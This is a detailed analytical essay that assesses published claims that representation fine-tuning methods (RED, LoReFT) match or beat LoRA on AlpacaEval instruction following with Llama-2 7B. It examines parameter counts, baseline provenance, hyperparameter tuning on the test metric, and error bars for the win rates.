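# Judging the claim that representation fine-tuning matches LoRA at following instructions

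## The methods compared and how AlpacaEval scores them

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further for a particular job, in this case following instructions. After its initial training, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it on requests paired with good answers until it replies to requests instead of extending them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Llama-2 7B, an openly available model that Meta released in 2023, has about 6.7 billion of them. Parameter-efficient methods freeze these parameters and train a small addition. The usual choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

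Two papers from early 2024 proposed methods that train far fewer parameters than LoRA. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) described representation editing, or RED, in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford followed with LoReFT in *ReFT* (2024). On Llama-2 7B, each method trains about 262,000 parameters, against 8.39 million for the LoRA set-up in the same comparison, and each scored at least as high as LoRA on the AlpacaEval test. Such methods can be called "tiny-budget interventions", meaning trained changes to a frozen model that use roughly 0.001% to 0.05% as many parameters as the model has.

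AlpacaEval produces a win rate, roughly how often an AI judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a fixed reference answer. Judging the claim requires knowing what each method changes inside the model and how AlpacaEval turns 805 pairs of answers into one percentage.

### Hidden states and weights

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. The list for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, written h. Inside a layer, an attention block lets each position use information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every possible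 next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

The model's weights are the matrices that transform the hidden states. They stay the same for every input, while the hidden states vary with the text. LoRA changes the weights, whereas RED and LoReFT leave them alone and change the hidden states. Wu and colleagues argue that changing hidden states takes fewer parameters because a change to a hidden state of width n needs on the order of n numbers, while an unrestricted change to a weight matrix needs on the order of n². At a width of 4,096, that is about four thousand numbers against 16.8 million.

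Training is much the same for all the methods. The examples come from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues kept the answer with the highest mean score. The model learns to predict that answer token by token, and training adjusts the method's trainable parameters.

### LoRA

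Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input x into xW. Full fine-tuning may change any entry of W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

h = xW + α·xDU

Here D has 4,096 rows and r columns, and U has r rows and 4,096 columns. The correction maps x to r numbers and then maps those back to 4,096. The rank r determines the number of trainable parameters, and the constant α scales the correction. After training, one can add αDU to W permanently, so a LoRA-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

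Wu and colleagues describe placing these rank-16 corrections beside the query and value matrices in every attention block. Each correction has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters. The 32 layers contain 64 such matrices, so the corrections have 8,388,608 parameters in total, the 8.39 million given in the published comparison.

That figure applies to one configuration of LoRA, not to LoRA in general. In the commonsense-reasoning comparisons in *ReFT*, the LoRA baseline trains 0.826% of a 7B model, between six and seven times the share it trains here. LoRA can also be smaller. At rank 1 on the same 64 matrices, it would need only 524,288 parameters, twice as many as RED. Wu and colleagues did test LoRA at rank 1, but on a much smaller model (GPT-2 medium) and on turning structured data into sentences, where RED was slightly ahead or level on four of five metrics. So "a thirtieth of LoRA" is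 true of the set-up tested, but the comparison doesn't show how much smaller LoRA could be before its instruction following suffered.

### RED

RED gives every layer two trained vectors, a scale s and a bias b, each 4,096 numbers long. It applies them to the output of the layer's feed-forward block:

h′ = s ⊙ h + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the first number of s multiplies the first number of h, and so on. Training starts with every entry of s at 1 and every entry of b at 0, so the edited model initially behaves exactly like the original. Within a layer, the same s and b apply at every token position, including the tokens the model has generated.

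This edit is simple because each number in h′ depends only on the number in the same position in h. The bias contributes more than the scale, at least on the classification tasks where Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately. On three datasets with RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, removing the scale lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and removing the bias lowered it by 12.4. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers make 262,144 parameters, exactly 1/32 of the LoRA count.

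### LoReFT

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, is the Stanford group's name for a whole family of methods. A member of the family trains small functions that edit a frozen model's hidden states, and for each function one specifies the layer and the token positions where it acts. RED fits that description formally, though *ReFT* would rather count it as an adapter (an added module), because it acts at all positions. The family's main method is LoReFT, low-rank linear subspace ReFT, and its edit is

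h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The W in this formula is a small trained matrix and has nothing to do with the model's own weights. It is easiest to read from the inside:

- R has r rows of 4,096 numbers. The rows all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, so they pick out r directions in the space of hidden states. Rh is a list of r numbers, the position of the current hidden state along those directions.
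- Wh + b is another list of r numbers, which the method computes from the same hidden state. These are the values that the state should have along the chosen directions.
- The difference Wh + b − Rh is how far the state has to move along each direction.
- Rᵀ, which is R turned on its side, converts those r distances back into a change of 4,096 numbers, and the edit adds that change to h.

As an example with invented numbers, let h be (5, 0, 2) and let R have the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), so Rh is 3. If Wh + b is 8, LoReFT moves the state by 5 along R's direction. This adds (3, 4, 0) to h and gives (8, 4, 2). The new state's position along R's direction is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, as intended, and the part of the state at right angles to that direction is unchanged. With rank 4 and real hidden states, LoReFT changes the state along four directions out of 4,096 and leaves the rest as it was.

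The formula comes from interpretability research. To test whether a model stores a concept in certain directions, researchers run the model on two texts and copy the second text's values along those directions into the first text's hidden state. LoReFT changes the hidden state in the same way, but learns the values instead of taking them from a second text. *ReFT* also tests a simpler variant, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the right-angle condition. This leaves h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), which the paper describes as LoRA applied directly to hidden states.

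Unlike RED, LoReFT edits only the prompt. In the instruction-following runs, it edits the first five and last five prompt tokens at layers 3, 9, 18 and 24, and these edits affect the answer through attention. Stanford's *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), a post by the same group, calls the resulting control over long answers unexpected and speculates that putting the first few tokens of a reply into the right state may be enough. However, on arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, LoReFT averaged 42.6% on a 7B model, compared with 46.9% for LoRA, and *ReFT* suggests that longer generations weaken the effect of the edit.

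LoReFT edits the hidden states at the first five and last five positions of the prompt. Each request goes into a fixed template that begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task". A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the first five are identical for every request, and LoReFT can only change them in the same way each time. Only the edits at the last five positions can respond to the request, because attention has already brought information about it there.

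### How many parameters each method trains

| Method | What it trains in Llama-2 7B | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 6,738,415,616 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | corrections to 64 attention matrices | 8,388,608 | 0.1245% |
| RED | a scale and a bias in each of 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0039% |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | eight edits in four layers | 262,176 | 0.0039% |

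The last row needs some justification. In a single rank-4 edit, R and W have 4 × 4,096 entries each and b has four, for a total of 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 parameters. Stanford NLP's guide to pyreft, the group's software library for these methods, shows the same count for one rank-4 edit of a Llama-2 7B model. Eight edits make 262,176 parameters, which is the 0.0039% that *ReFT* reports. But the paper's table of settings for these runs lists four layers and "tied" weights. With tied weights, each layer has one edit that is used at both ends of the prompt, so four layers would have four edits and 131,088 parameters, or 0.0019%. The same discrepancy appears in the post from Stanford, which describes the run as four-layer and rank-4 but gives it 262K parameters.

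The paper's other experiments indicate that "tied" means one edit per layer in its parameter counts and "untied" means two. For arithmetic, the chosen LoReFT settings were tied weights in all 32 layers, with a published share of 0.031%. One edit per layer at rank 8, the lowest rank in that search, gives exactly this share. The chosen DiReFT settings were untied weights in eight layers at rank 16. Their share was also 0.031%, which requires two edits per layer, one for the start of the prompt and one for the end. Four layers at rank 4 with a share of 0.0039% is therefore the untied arrangement.

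Tied edits at rank 8 would produce the same total, but the released weights are evidence against that. In zhengxuanzenwu's *Loreft1k-Llama-2-7b-hf*, the first author's public copy of the version trained on 1,000 examples, the layer 18 edit is a 100 kB file containing both 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. If one of the two matrices is in each format, a rank-4 edit takes 98 kB and a rank-8 edit about twice as much. The corresponding file in pyvene's *reft_chat7b_1k*, a chat model uploaded by the same author, is the same size. Eight files of this size would take up less than a megabyte, which is consistent with the paper's description of the weights, but so would four.

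Stanford almost certainly trained eight separate rank-4 edits, two in each of four layers, and the "tied" mark in the table looks like a mistake. I infer this from the sizes and percentages, but I see no other setting within the paper's search that produces them all.

The difference matters for the headline claim because, with eight edits, LoReFT has 1/32 as many trainable parameters as LoRA and only 32 more than RED. With four edits, it would have had 1/64 as many as LoRA and half as many as RED.

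### Why a language model does the judging

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a program can check the chosen letter against a key. A request for a picnic menu has no key, because many different menus would do. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that automatic metrics that compare an answer with reference answers struggle with such requests, because it is hard to collect references that cover all the valid answers. People can still say which of two menus they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. But collecting live votes on that scale costs too much for a developer who wants to know whether the latest change to the training helped.

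AlpacaEval is a cheap stand-in for such votes. Its makers designed it as a development metric for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, and for AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on training from feedback. They randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length or style, because the human raters in their data had similar biases. That was defensible for an in-house tool, but it became a weakness once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard on which developers could compete by making their models' answers longer.

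### One prompt, then 805

The test set is a fixed list of 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues describe them as representative of what users typed into Alpaca's web demo, and Wu and colleagues describe them as simple instruction-following tasks.

Suppose an instruction asks for three ways to cut a household's water use. The tuned model writes an answer. In the RED and LoReFT runs, it always chose the most likely next token, with a penalty on repetition. The reference model, which is the same for every model tested, also has an answer to this instruction. AlpacaEval puts the two answers in random order, because judges can favour an answer for its position, and sends them to the judge with the instruction. The judge, another language model, outputs the probability that an answer is the better one. If the tuned model's answer came second and the judge gives the first answer a 0.3 chance of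 being better, the tuned model scores 0.7 on this prompt.

The win rate is the average of these scores over all the prompts, as a percentage:

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

where each p is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the reference model's. If the test had only three prompts, with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, the win rate would be 60%. When a judge merely names a winner, each p is 0 or 1 and the win rate is the plain share of prompts won. Swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. A single prompt that goes from a certain loss to a certain win moves the total by about 0.12 points.

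The judge compares LoReFT's answers with the reference answers and, in a separate run, compares LoRA's answers with the same references. It never compares the two methods' answers directly, so the resulting percentages do not show how often it would prefer one method's answer to the other's. Two models can beat weak reference answers about equally often even though a direct comparison would clearly favour one of them.

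### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

AlpacaEval 1.0 uses text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the reference model and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both, so the judge compares every tested answer with one of its own.

Scores from the two versions are on different scales. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has a win rate of 86.30% on AlpacaEval 1.0 in the results that *ReFT* reproduces, but Dubois and colleagues list it at 9.2% on version 2.0. The score is lower because version 2.0 uses a far stronger reference model and a different judge. One of these can also change without the other. While choosing LoReFT's settings, the Stanford group kept text-davinci-003 as the reference but used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, partly for speed and partly to avoid fitting the method to GPT-4's preferences.

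The published win rates for RED, LoReFT, and the LoRA and full fine-tuning baselines all come from AlpacaEval 1.0. They are between 80% and 86%, so GPT-4 preferred each model's response to text-davinci-003's on at least four in five of the 805 prompts. The differences between the models' win rates amount to a small share of those prompts.

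## Where each published win rate came from

The claim that interventions with very few trained parameters match or beat LoRA rests on seven win rates from two laboratories. Wu and colleagues at Fudan University published three of them in February 2024, after fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback in three ways. In April 2024 the Stanford group reprinted these three in *ReFT*, with an asterisk crediting Fudan, and added four of its own.

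| Method, on Llama-2 7B | Share of the model trained | Win rate | Who ran it | Status in *ReFT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.93 | Fudan | copied |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.1245% | 81.48 | Fudan | copied |
| RED | 0.0039% | 81.69 | Fudan | copied |
| LoReFT, 1,000 training examples | 0.0039% | 81.91 | Stanford | new run |
| LoReFT, half the rank | 0.0019% | 84.12 | Stanford | new run |
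| DiReFT | 0.0039% | 84.85 | Stanford | new run |
| LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.60 | Stanford | new run |

The Stanford group did not rerun any of the three baselines for this table. Each of its own figures is the average of two training runs with different random seeds. Wu and colleagues report five runs per method for their RoBERTa experiments and three for GPT-2, but don't say how many they ran for Llama-2. The Stanford table also lists win rates copied from AlpacaEval's makers for three ready-made chat models, including two of Meta's that score below LoReFT.

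RED's lead over LoRA is 0.21 points, or fewer than two of the 805 prompts. LoReFT's lead over the same LoRA run is 4.12 points, or about 33 prompts. Whether or not chance could produce either gap, the larger one is between results from different laboratories. With the full training set, Fudan's three methods all score between 80.93 and 81.69 despite differing greatly in size, while every Stanford result lies between 84.12 and 85.60.

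No method appears in both groups, so the table can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the laboratory. If the Stanford group had rerun RED and got about 81.7, that would have been good evidence that the two set-ups were interchangeable and that LoReFT itself accounts for the remaining difference. A result near 85 would have pointed to something else in the Stanford set-up. Rerunning LoRA would have been more useful still, because the headline claim is about LoRA.

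The row for 1,000 examples has a similar gap. LoReFT scored 81.91 with about 1/64 of the data, slightly above Fudan's LoRA with all of it. This could mean that LoReFT learns from unusually few examples. It could also mean that any sensible method gets a base model past 80% on this test with 1,000 good examples, and only a LoRA run on the same 1,000 would tell the two apart. Neither laboratory reports one. (A footnote to this row refers to "our Llama-2 Chat 7B", which might suggest that the run started from Meta's chat model. The row itself lists plain Llama-2 7B, and the first author's released copy of the weights carries the base model's name, so the footnote presumably means the chat model that Stanford made.)

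### What the two laboratories held constant

The Stanford group took care to make its runs comparable with Fudan's. Both groups used the same base model, training set and test, cut training texts off at 768 tokens, and trained in batches of 128 examples.

Both groups also generated answers with the same settings. Wu and colleagues set the repetition penalty to 1.1 and barred the model from repeating any run of five tokens, and the Stanford group adopted these settings explicitly to make the comparison fair. A small model that always picks the most likely token tends to fall into loops, and a judge will mark down a looping answer whatever the model has learned. If only one group had suppressed loops, the win rates would have been nearly useless for comparing training methods.

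Stanford allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and used the prompt template from Stanford's Alpaca project. In describing its Llama-2 settings, Fudan gives neither an answer limit nor a template. Both groups identify the judge only as GPT-4, although OpenAI served several versions under that name. A difference in answer limit, template or judge version might shift a win rate by a point or so, or not at all. If the baseline had been rerun, these factors would have affected both sides equally.

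### One setting for LoRA

The methods differ more in how they were trained. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the training data. Both are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes before training.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RED | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Fudan | Fudan | Fudan | Stanford |
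| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Search reported for this task | none | none | none | rank, layers, positions, tied weights, dropout, batch size, epochs |
| Score that guided the choice | TruthfulQA, between epochs | TruthfulQA, between epochs | TruthfulQA, between epochs | AlpacaEval 1.0, between settings |

For LoRA, the appendix to Wu and colleagues lists one configuration: rank 16, a scaling coefficient of 16, dropout of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and three epochs. It gives no range of values tried and no reason for choosing these. The values are not unusual, and the team may well have tried others without reporting it, but a reader can't tell whether 81.48 is near the best LoRA can do here or well short of it. Part of Wu and colleagues' own case for RED is that LoRA is sensitive to such choices. They argue that its rank is hard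 to choose because a high rank uses more resources and may overfit, while a low one may harm performance.

The clearest difference is the number of epochs. With some 64,000 examples in batches of 128, one epoch is about 500 training steps, so LoRA trained for at most 1,500 steps, RED for up to 5,000 and LoReFT for 6,000. LoRA has 32 times as many parameters to adjust and may need fewer steps, and ten epochs might make it overfit. The difference could therefore be fair, but nobody reports having checked. In their RoBERTa-base experiments, Wu and colleagues trained every method for the same number of epochs (20 or 40, depending on the dataset) and chose between checkpoints on held-out validation data. RED averaged 84.3 in those experiments and LoRA averaged 84.7.

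For Llama-2, they instead tested the model after each epoch on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used the checkpoint with the best score for all the other tests, choosing from three checkpoints for LoRA and ten for RED. This difference gives neither method an obvious advantage on AlpacaEval, because they didn't select checkpoints by AlpacaEval score. But GPT-4 might have rated the answers of another LoRA checkpoint higher than those of the one that scored 81.48.

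The same checkpoints were also tested on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. RED averaged 54.09, LoRA 55.13 and full fine-tuning 56.19. RED came first on TruthfulQA, the test Wu and colleagues had used to pick its checkpoint, and last on the other five. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 55.4 for RED, 57.2 for LoRA and 58.0 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA's lead over RED grows from about one point to 1.8. Wu and colleagues call RED's leaderboard results competitive, which is fair for so small a method, but the larger methods kept or gained some ability that the AlpacaEval win rates don't measure.

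The LoRA win rate that *ReFT* copied is also in doubt because the Fudan group applied LoRA only to the attention blocks. *ReFT* notes, in a footnote about a different LoRA configuration, that earlier work had found attention-only LoRA to be sub-optimal. By its own account, then, the copied win rate came from a weaker form of LoRA.

### No LoRA of equal size

An intervention with very few parameters might do well on AlpacaEval because editing hidden states uses parameters efficiently, or because following simple instructions takes very few parameters with any method. A LoRA of the same size on the same model would help to decide between these explanations. It would be easy to construct, since rank-1 corrections to the 32 value matrices alone have 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 parameters, exactly as many as RED. Neither laboratory reports results for any small LoRA on Llama-2.

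The closest test is Fudan's rank-1 test on GPT-2 medium. At its ordinary rank, with 0.8 million parameters, LoRA beat RED on all five metrics. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written sentences, it scored 67.43 to RED's 64.86. At rank 1, LoRA's BLEU score fell to 64.51 and it no longer led RED. The larger LoRA therefore performed better than the smaller one on that task. With Llama-2 on AlpacaEval, the larger LoRA had no lead over RED.

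This contrast has at least three possible explanations. Instruction following may need fewer trained parameters than the GPT-2 task did, partly because Llama-2 is a far more capable model before fine-tuning. The LoRA run on Llama-2 may have been under-trained. AlpacaEval 1.0 may also be too coarse to detect the difference, which fits the leaderboard results above. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and more than one could be.

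Stanford's runs don't supply the missing comparison either. The search for LoReFT's settings stopped at rank 6, so no LoReFT run has close to as many parameters as LoRA. When LoReFT's parameters doubled from 0.0019% to 0.0039% of the model, its win rate rose from 84.12 to 85.60. LoRA, with 32 times as many parameters as the larger LoReFT, scored four points lower than it. This pattern would be strange if parameter count determined the win rate, which suggests that the difference comes from where the method acts, how the laboratory trained it, or both.

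### How Stanford chose LoReFT's settings

The Stanford group searched for its settings with an older model and different training data. It fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2 7B, on Alpaca-52K, which contains 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003. It scored each tuned model with AlpacaEval 1.0, then used the best settings to fine-tune Llama-2 on UltraFeedback.

The search covered four choices of prompt positions, three sets of layers, six ranks, tied or untied weights, two dropout values, four batch sizes and five training lengths, which make 5,760 combinations. The group doesn't report how many it tried, presumably a small fraction. The learning rate stayed at 0.0009, which had scored best of seven values in the group's search for arithmetic settings. LoReFT used the longest training (12 epochs), the largest batch size (128) and the largest set of layers because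 those values had scored best in the search. DiReFT used the same settings.

Those tuning runs very likely answered the same 805 prompts as the final test, though *ReFT* does not confirm it. AlpacaEval 1.0 is a fixed list of prompts, and *ReFT* names that version, with text-davinci-003 as the reference model, for both tuning and the final test. It also describes no data split for instruction following, although it does for other tasks. For arithmetic, the group set aside the last 300 training examples of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and tuned on those. For the GLUE classification tasks, it split the validation data in two and kept one half for the final test.

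The group may instead have held back some prompts from Alpaca-52K and used the dataset's existing answers, which text-davinci-003 wrote, as references. But the description mentions no held-back prompts, and "Alpaca-Eval v1.0" would be an odd name for such a test.

On the likelier reading, the procedure fits poorly with the group's stated reason for it. The group writes that it chose Alpaca-52K and LLaMA-7B "to prevent test-set hill-climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a system and keeping whatever raises the test score. Elsewhere it writes that it tunes only on development sets that share no examples with the test sets. Alpaca-52K was separate from the final training data, but on that reading the tuning runs used it for training examples and AlpacaEval for scoring, so the separation would not prevent hill-climbing on the test set.

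### How much the overlap could matter

The overlap is less damaging than it could have been. Between tuning and the final test, the Stanford group changed the base model, the training data and the judge (GPT-4 Turbo for tuning, GPT-4 for the test). It also trained the final models anew, so a lucky run during the search could not raise the scores in the table. Only a short list of settings carried over, and choosing the rank, layers and epochs leaves little room to overfit to the 805 prompts.

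Such a list can carry over a fit to the metric. If GPT-4 Turbo scores a certain kind of answer higher, and 12 epochs produce more of it than three, the search will choose 12 epochs. GPT-4 comes from the same company and may well have similar biases, in which case LoReFT would keep its advantage even on new prompts. Tuning with a different judge is a reasonable precaution and probably helps with quirks that only one of the two models has, but it can't help with a preference they share.

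The unequal treatment of LoRA seems a bigger problem than the reused prompts. The Stanford group chose LoReFT's settings based on their AlpacaEval score. As far as the published account shows, nobody chose LoRA's settings based on any score, and its checkpoint was the one that scored best on TruthfulQA. Tuning only one method for the test would favour that method even if every prompt had been new.

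How many points LoRA would gain from the same tuning is unknown. LoReFT's own results give a rough hint, since halving the rank alone lowered its win rate by 1.48 points, more than a third of its 4.12-point lead over LoRA. Nobody has reported varying LoRA's learning rate, its number of epochs or the matrices it corrects in this set-up. A proper search might well recover a good part of the lead, but assuming it would recover all of it would be rash, because Fudan's values may already be close to the best.

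### The case for the Stanford group

Copying baselines is normal in this field, and there is a decent argument for it, since researchers who run a competing method themselves have little incentive to tune it well. Using another laboratory's number at least avoids that problem. Fudan had no stake in LoReFT, though it did have one in RED, which it was presenting as a rival to LoRA. The Stanford group says it uses tuned scores from earlier work whenever it can.

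The version of *ReFT* published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds a sentence saying that all the baseline results come from Liu and colleagues, who introduced a variant of LoRA called DoRA, and represent the best performance after tuning. The commonsense-reasoning table does credit Liu and colleagues. But the instruction-following table credits Wu and colleagues for LoRA, RED and full fine-tuning, so the new sentence doesn't cover the 81.48 win rate.

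The results on commonsense reasoning are a better defence. The settings for those tasks were chosen on the 300 arithmetic examples, which are unrelated to the test questions, and LoReFT still beat LoRA on Llama-2 7B by 81.8% to 77.6%. Those baselines are also copied, but tuning on the test can't explain the lead, so LoReFT is evidently capable on some tasks. However, the commonsense tasks don't measure how well it handles long answers, since the model only has to output a choice. On the arithmetic tasks, where the model writes out its reasoning and the settings were also chosen without using the test questions, LoReFT trailed LoRA. Among the tasks that require long answers, LoReFT therefore leads only on instruction following, where its settings were chosen using the test metric. Arithmetic and instruction following differ in plenty of other ways, so this is a reason for caution more than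 an explanation.

The preprint of *ReFT* also criticises much of the literature for raising scores directly on test sets. It calls for benchmarks that allow comparisons with matched compute or time for tuning and forbid selection on the test set. The limitations section of the NeurIPS version no longer contains this passage. Wu and colleagues had similarly criticised earlier work on GLUE, where researchers tested after every epoch and reported the best result. Both laboratories therefore knew about this problem and guarded against it on other tasks. The instruction-following comparison still falls short of the preprint's standard, because the tuning effort was unequal and the selection used the test's own score.

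### How the claim travels

The Stanford group qualifies its claim less in the introduction to *ReFT* than in its discussion of the table. In that discussion, the group writes that LoReFT outperforms all *reported* fine-tuning methods, which is accurate. In the introduction, it claims state-of-the-art performance on instruction following "against the strongest PEFTs" (parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods). The group names LoRA and DoRA as the strongest. The instruction-following table doesn't include DoRA, and it includes LoRA only as Fudan ran it.

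The abstract also describes ReFT as 15 to 65 times as parameter-efficient as LoRA. The upper figure matches the half-rank LoReFT run, whose published share of trained parameters is 0.0019%, about 65 times smaller than LoRA's 0.1245%. The 65 therefore depends on one rank-16 LoRA configuration that the Stanford team neither chose nor ran. A rank-8 LoRA on the same matrices would have halved the ratio.

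Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it runs, belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. They rate each family of methods on eight criteria and give optimization-based steering, the family in which they place ReFT, a plus for reliability. To support that rating, they say that LoReFT achieves state-of-the-art results on commonsense reasoning and instruction following and performs consistently across domains and model sizes. They cite only *ReFT* for this.

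Their definition of reliability asks for stable behaviour under repeated trials, varied inputs and changed conditions. *ReFT* gives little evidence of any of these for instruction following. It reports the average of two runs on one base model of one size, without the spread between the runs. It covers more models on other tasks, but those include arithmetic, where its results are neither state of the art nor especially consistent with the rest. The citation supports a claim of high average scores much better than one of stable behaviour. The same entry on compute efficiency repeats the figure of 15 to 65 times.

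Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments and describe their ratings as a qualitative synthesis of earlier results, "indicative rather than definitive". They give both ReFT and LoRA a plus for reliability, so they are not ranking ReFT above LoRA. They also observe that steering research mostly compares steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. However, a March 2026 study does compare LoReFT with LoRA and full fine-tuning, using length-controlled scoring.

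## Whether the scores differ, and what would count as parity

RED leads LoRA by 0.21 points and LoReFT leads it by 4.12, but another 805 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different win rates. Neither laboratory gives an error bar for these scores, but a reader can estimate one from the win rate and the number of prompts.

### The standard error of one win rate

Suppose the judge names a winner on every prompt, so a prompt scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let p be the model's chance of winning on a randomly drawn prompt. A win is 1 − p above the average and has probability p, while a loss is p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

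p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For LoRA, p is 0.8148 and n is 805, so the standard error is √(0.1509 / 805) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so LoRA's runs from 78.8% to 84.2%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true win rate.

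The calculation treats the prompts as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats a test's questions as a random draw from a larger unseen population that the researcher wants to learn about. Someone interested only in these 805 prompts could ignore this source of error, but hardly anyone is.

The formula also assumes that verdicts are binary and prompts independent. The first assumption is harmless, because if the judge gives probabilities instead of naming winners, the scores vary less around the same mean and the formula makes the interval too wide. Dependence between prompts makes it too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. AlpacaEval doesn't have groups like that, so its correction is probably much smaller, but near-duplicate requests would still call for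 a wider interval.

### The gaps between methods

For two independent scores, the variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This gives the following rough intervals for each method's lead over Fudan's LoRA run:

| Compared with LoRA (81.48) | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RED | +0.21 | −3.6 to +4.0 |
| LoReFT, 1,000 training examples | +0.43 | −3.4 to +4.2 |
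| LoReFT, half the rank | +2.64 | −1.0 to +6.3 |
| DiReFT | +3.37 | −0.3 to +7.0 |
| LoReFT | +4.12 | +0.5 to +7.7 |

Only the full LoReFT run has an interval that excludes zero. If the two methods were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up about once in 40 comparisons. *ReFT* also says that LoReFT still outperforms the other fine-tuning methods with half the parameters or 1/64 of the data. That is true of the measured scores, but chance could easily account for both leads. It could also account for the 1.48 points that LoReFT lost when its rank was halved.

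LoReFT's lead is slightly less secure than its row suggests. It is the largest of several gaps, and the largest is more likely to exceed a threshold by luck than a gap chosen in advance. This is a weak objection, because LoReFT was the Stanford group's main method. Still, it would be cleaner to test first whether any of the models differ, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out such a test for models that answered the same questions.

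The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the choice of prompts. If differences between the two laboratories' set-ups gave LoReFT a one-point advantage, correcting for that would change the interval to −0.5 to +6.7.

### What pairing and repeated training would change

The table treats the two sets of verdicts as unrelated, but both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both and some are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out if one subtracts the scores prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models take the same test, and gives the standard error as

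√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. The published percentages don't reveal ρ. A fairly high value is plausible, since the models share a base model and training data. At a correlation of 0.5, RED's interval would narrow to between −2.5 and +2.9, and LoReFT's to between +1.6 and +6.7. Anyone with the saved verdicts could do this calculation at no extra cost.

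Training adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out, because two runs of one method with different random seeds produce slightly different models with slightly different true win rates. LoReFT's score is an average of two runs, which halves the variance from this source. Both runs answered the same 805 prompts, so the second run doesn't increase the number of prompts.

Suppose that a method's true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, and that LoRA's score comes from a single run. LoReFT's unpaired interval then becomes −0.2 to +8.5, which includes zero. With pairing at a correlation of 0.5, it would be +0.6 to +7.6. The actual spread is unknown because Wu and colleagues give standard deviations for their RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiments but not for Llama-2. The difference between LoReFT's two runs would have shown how large a gap can appear when the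 method is the same.

That comparison is a simple form of the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The paper also cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard errors here were too small by that much, LoReFT's lead over LoRA would no longer be distinguishable from zero in the unpaired analysis.

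### No difference found, not worse, and better

RED's interval includes zero, so the test did not detect a difference between RED and LoRA. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. With 50 prompts instead of 805, the same calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 points, so the interval would still include zero if RED scored 10 points below LoRA.

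A claim of parity needs a margin, the largest difference one is prepared to ignore. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new method is worse by more than the margin. The method passes if the lower end of the interval for its lead is above minus the margin. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below the margin. Showing that the method is better requires the lower end to be above zero.

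| Claim | RED against LoRA | LoReFT against LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Better | not shown | shown, narrowly |
| Not worse by more than 2 points | not shown | shown |
| Not worse by more than 5 points | shown | shown |
| Within 2 points either way | not shown | not shown |
| Within 5 points either way | shown | not shown |

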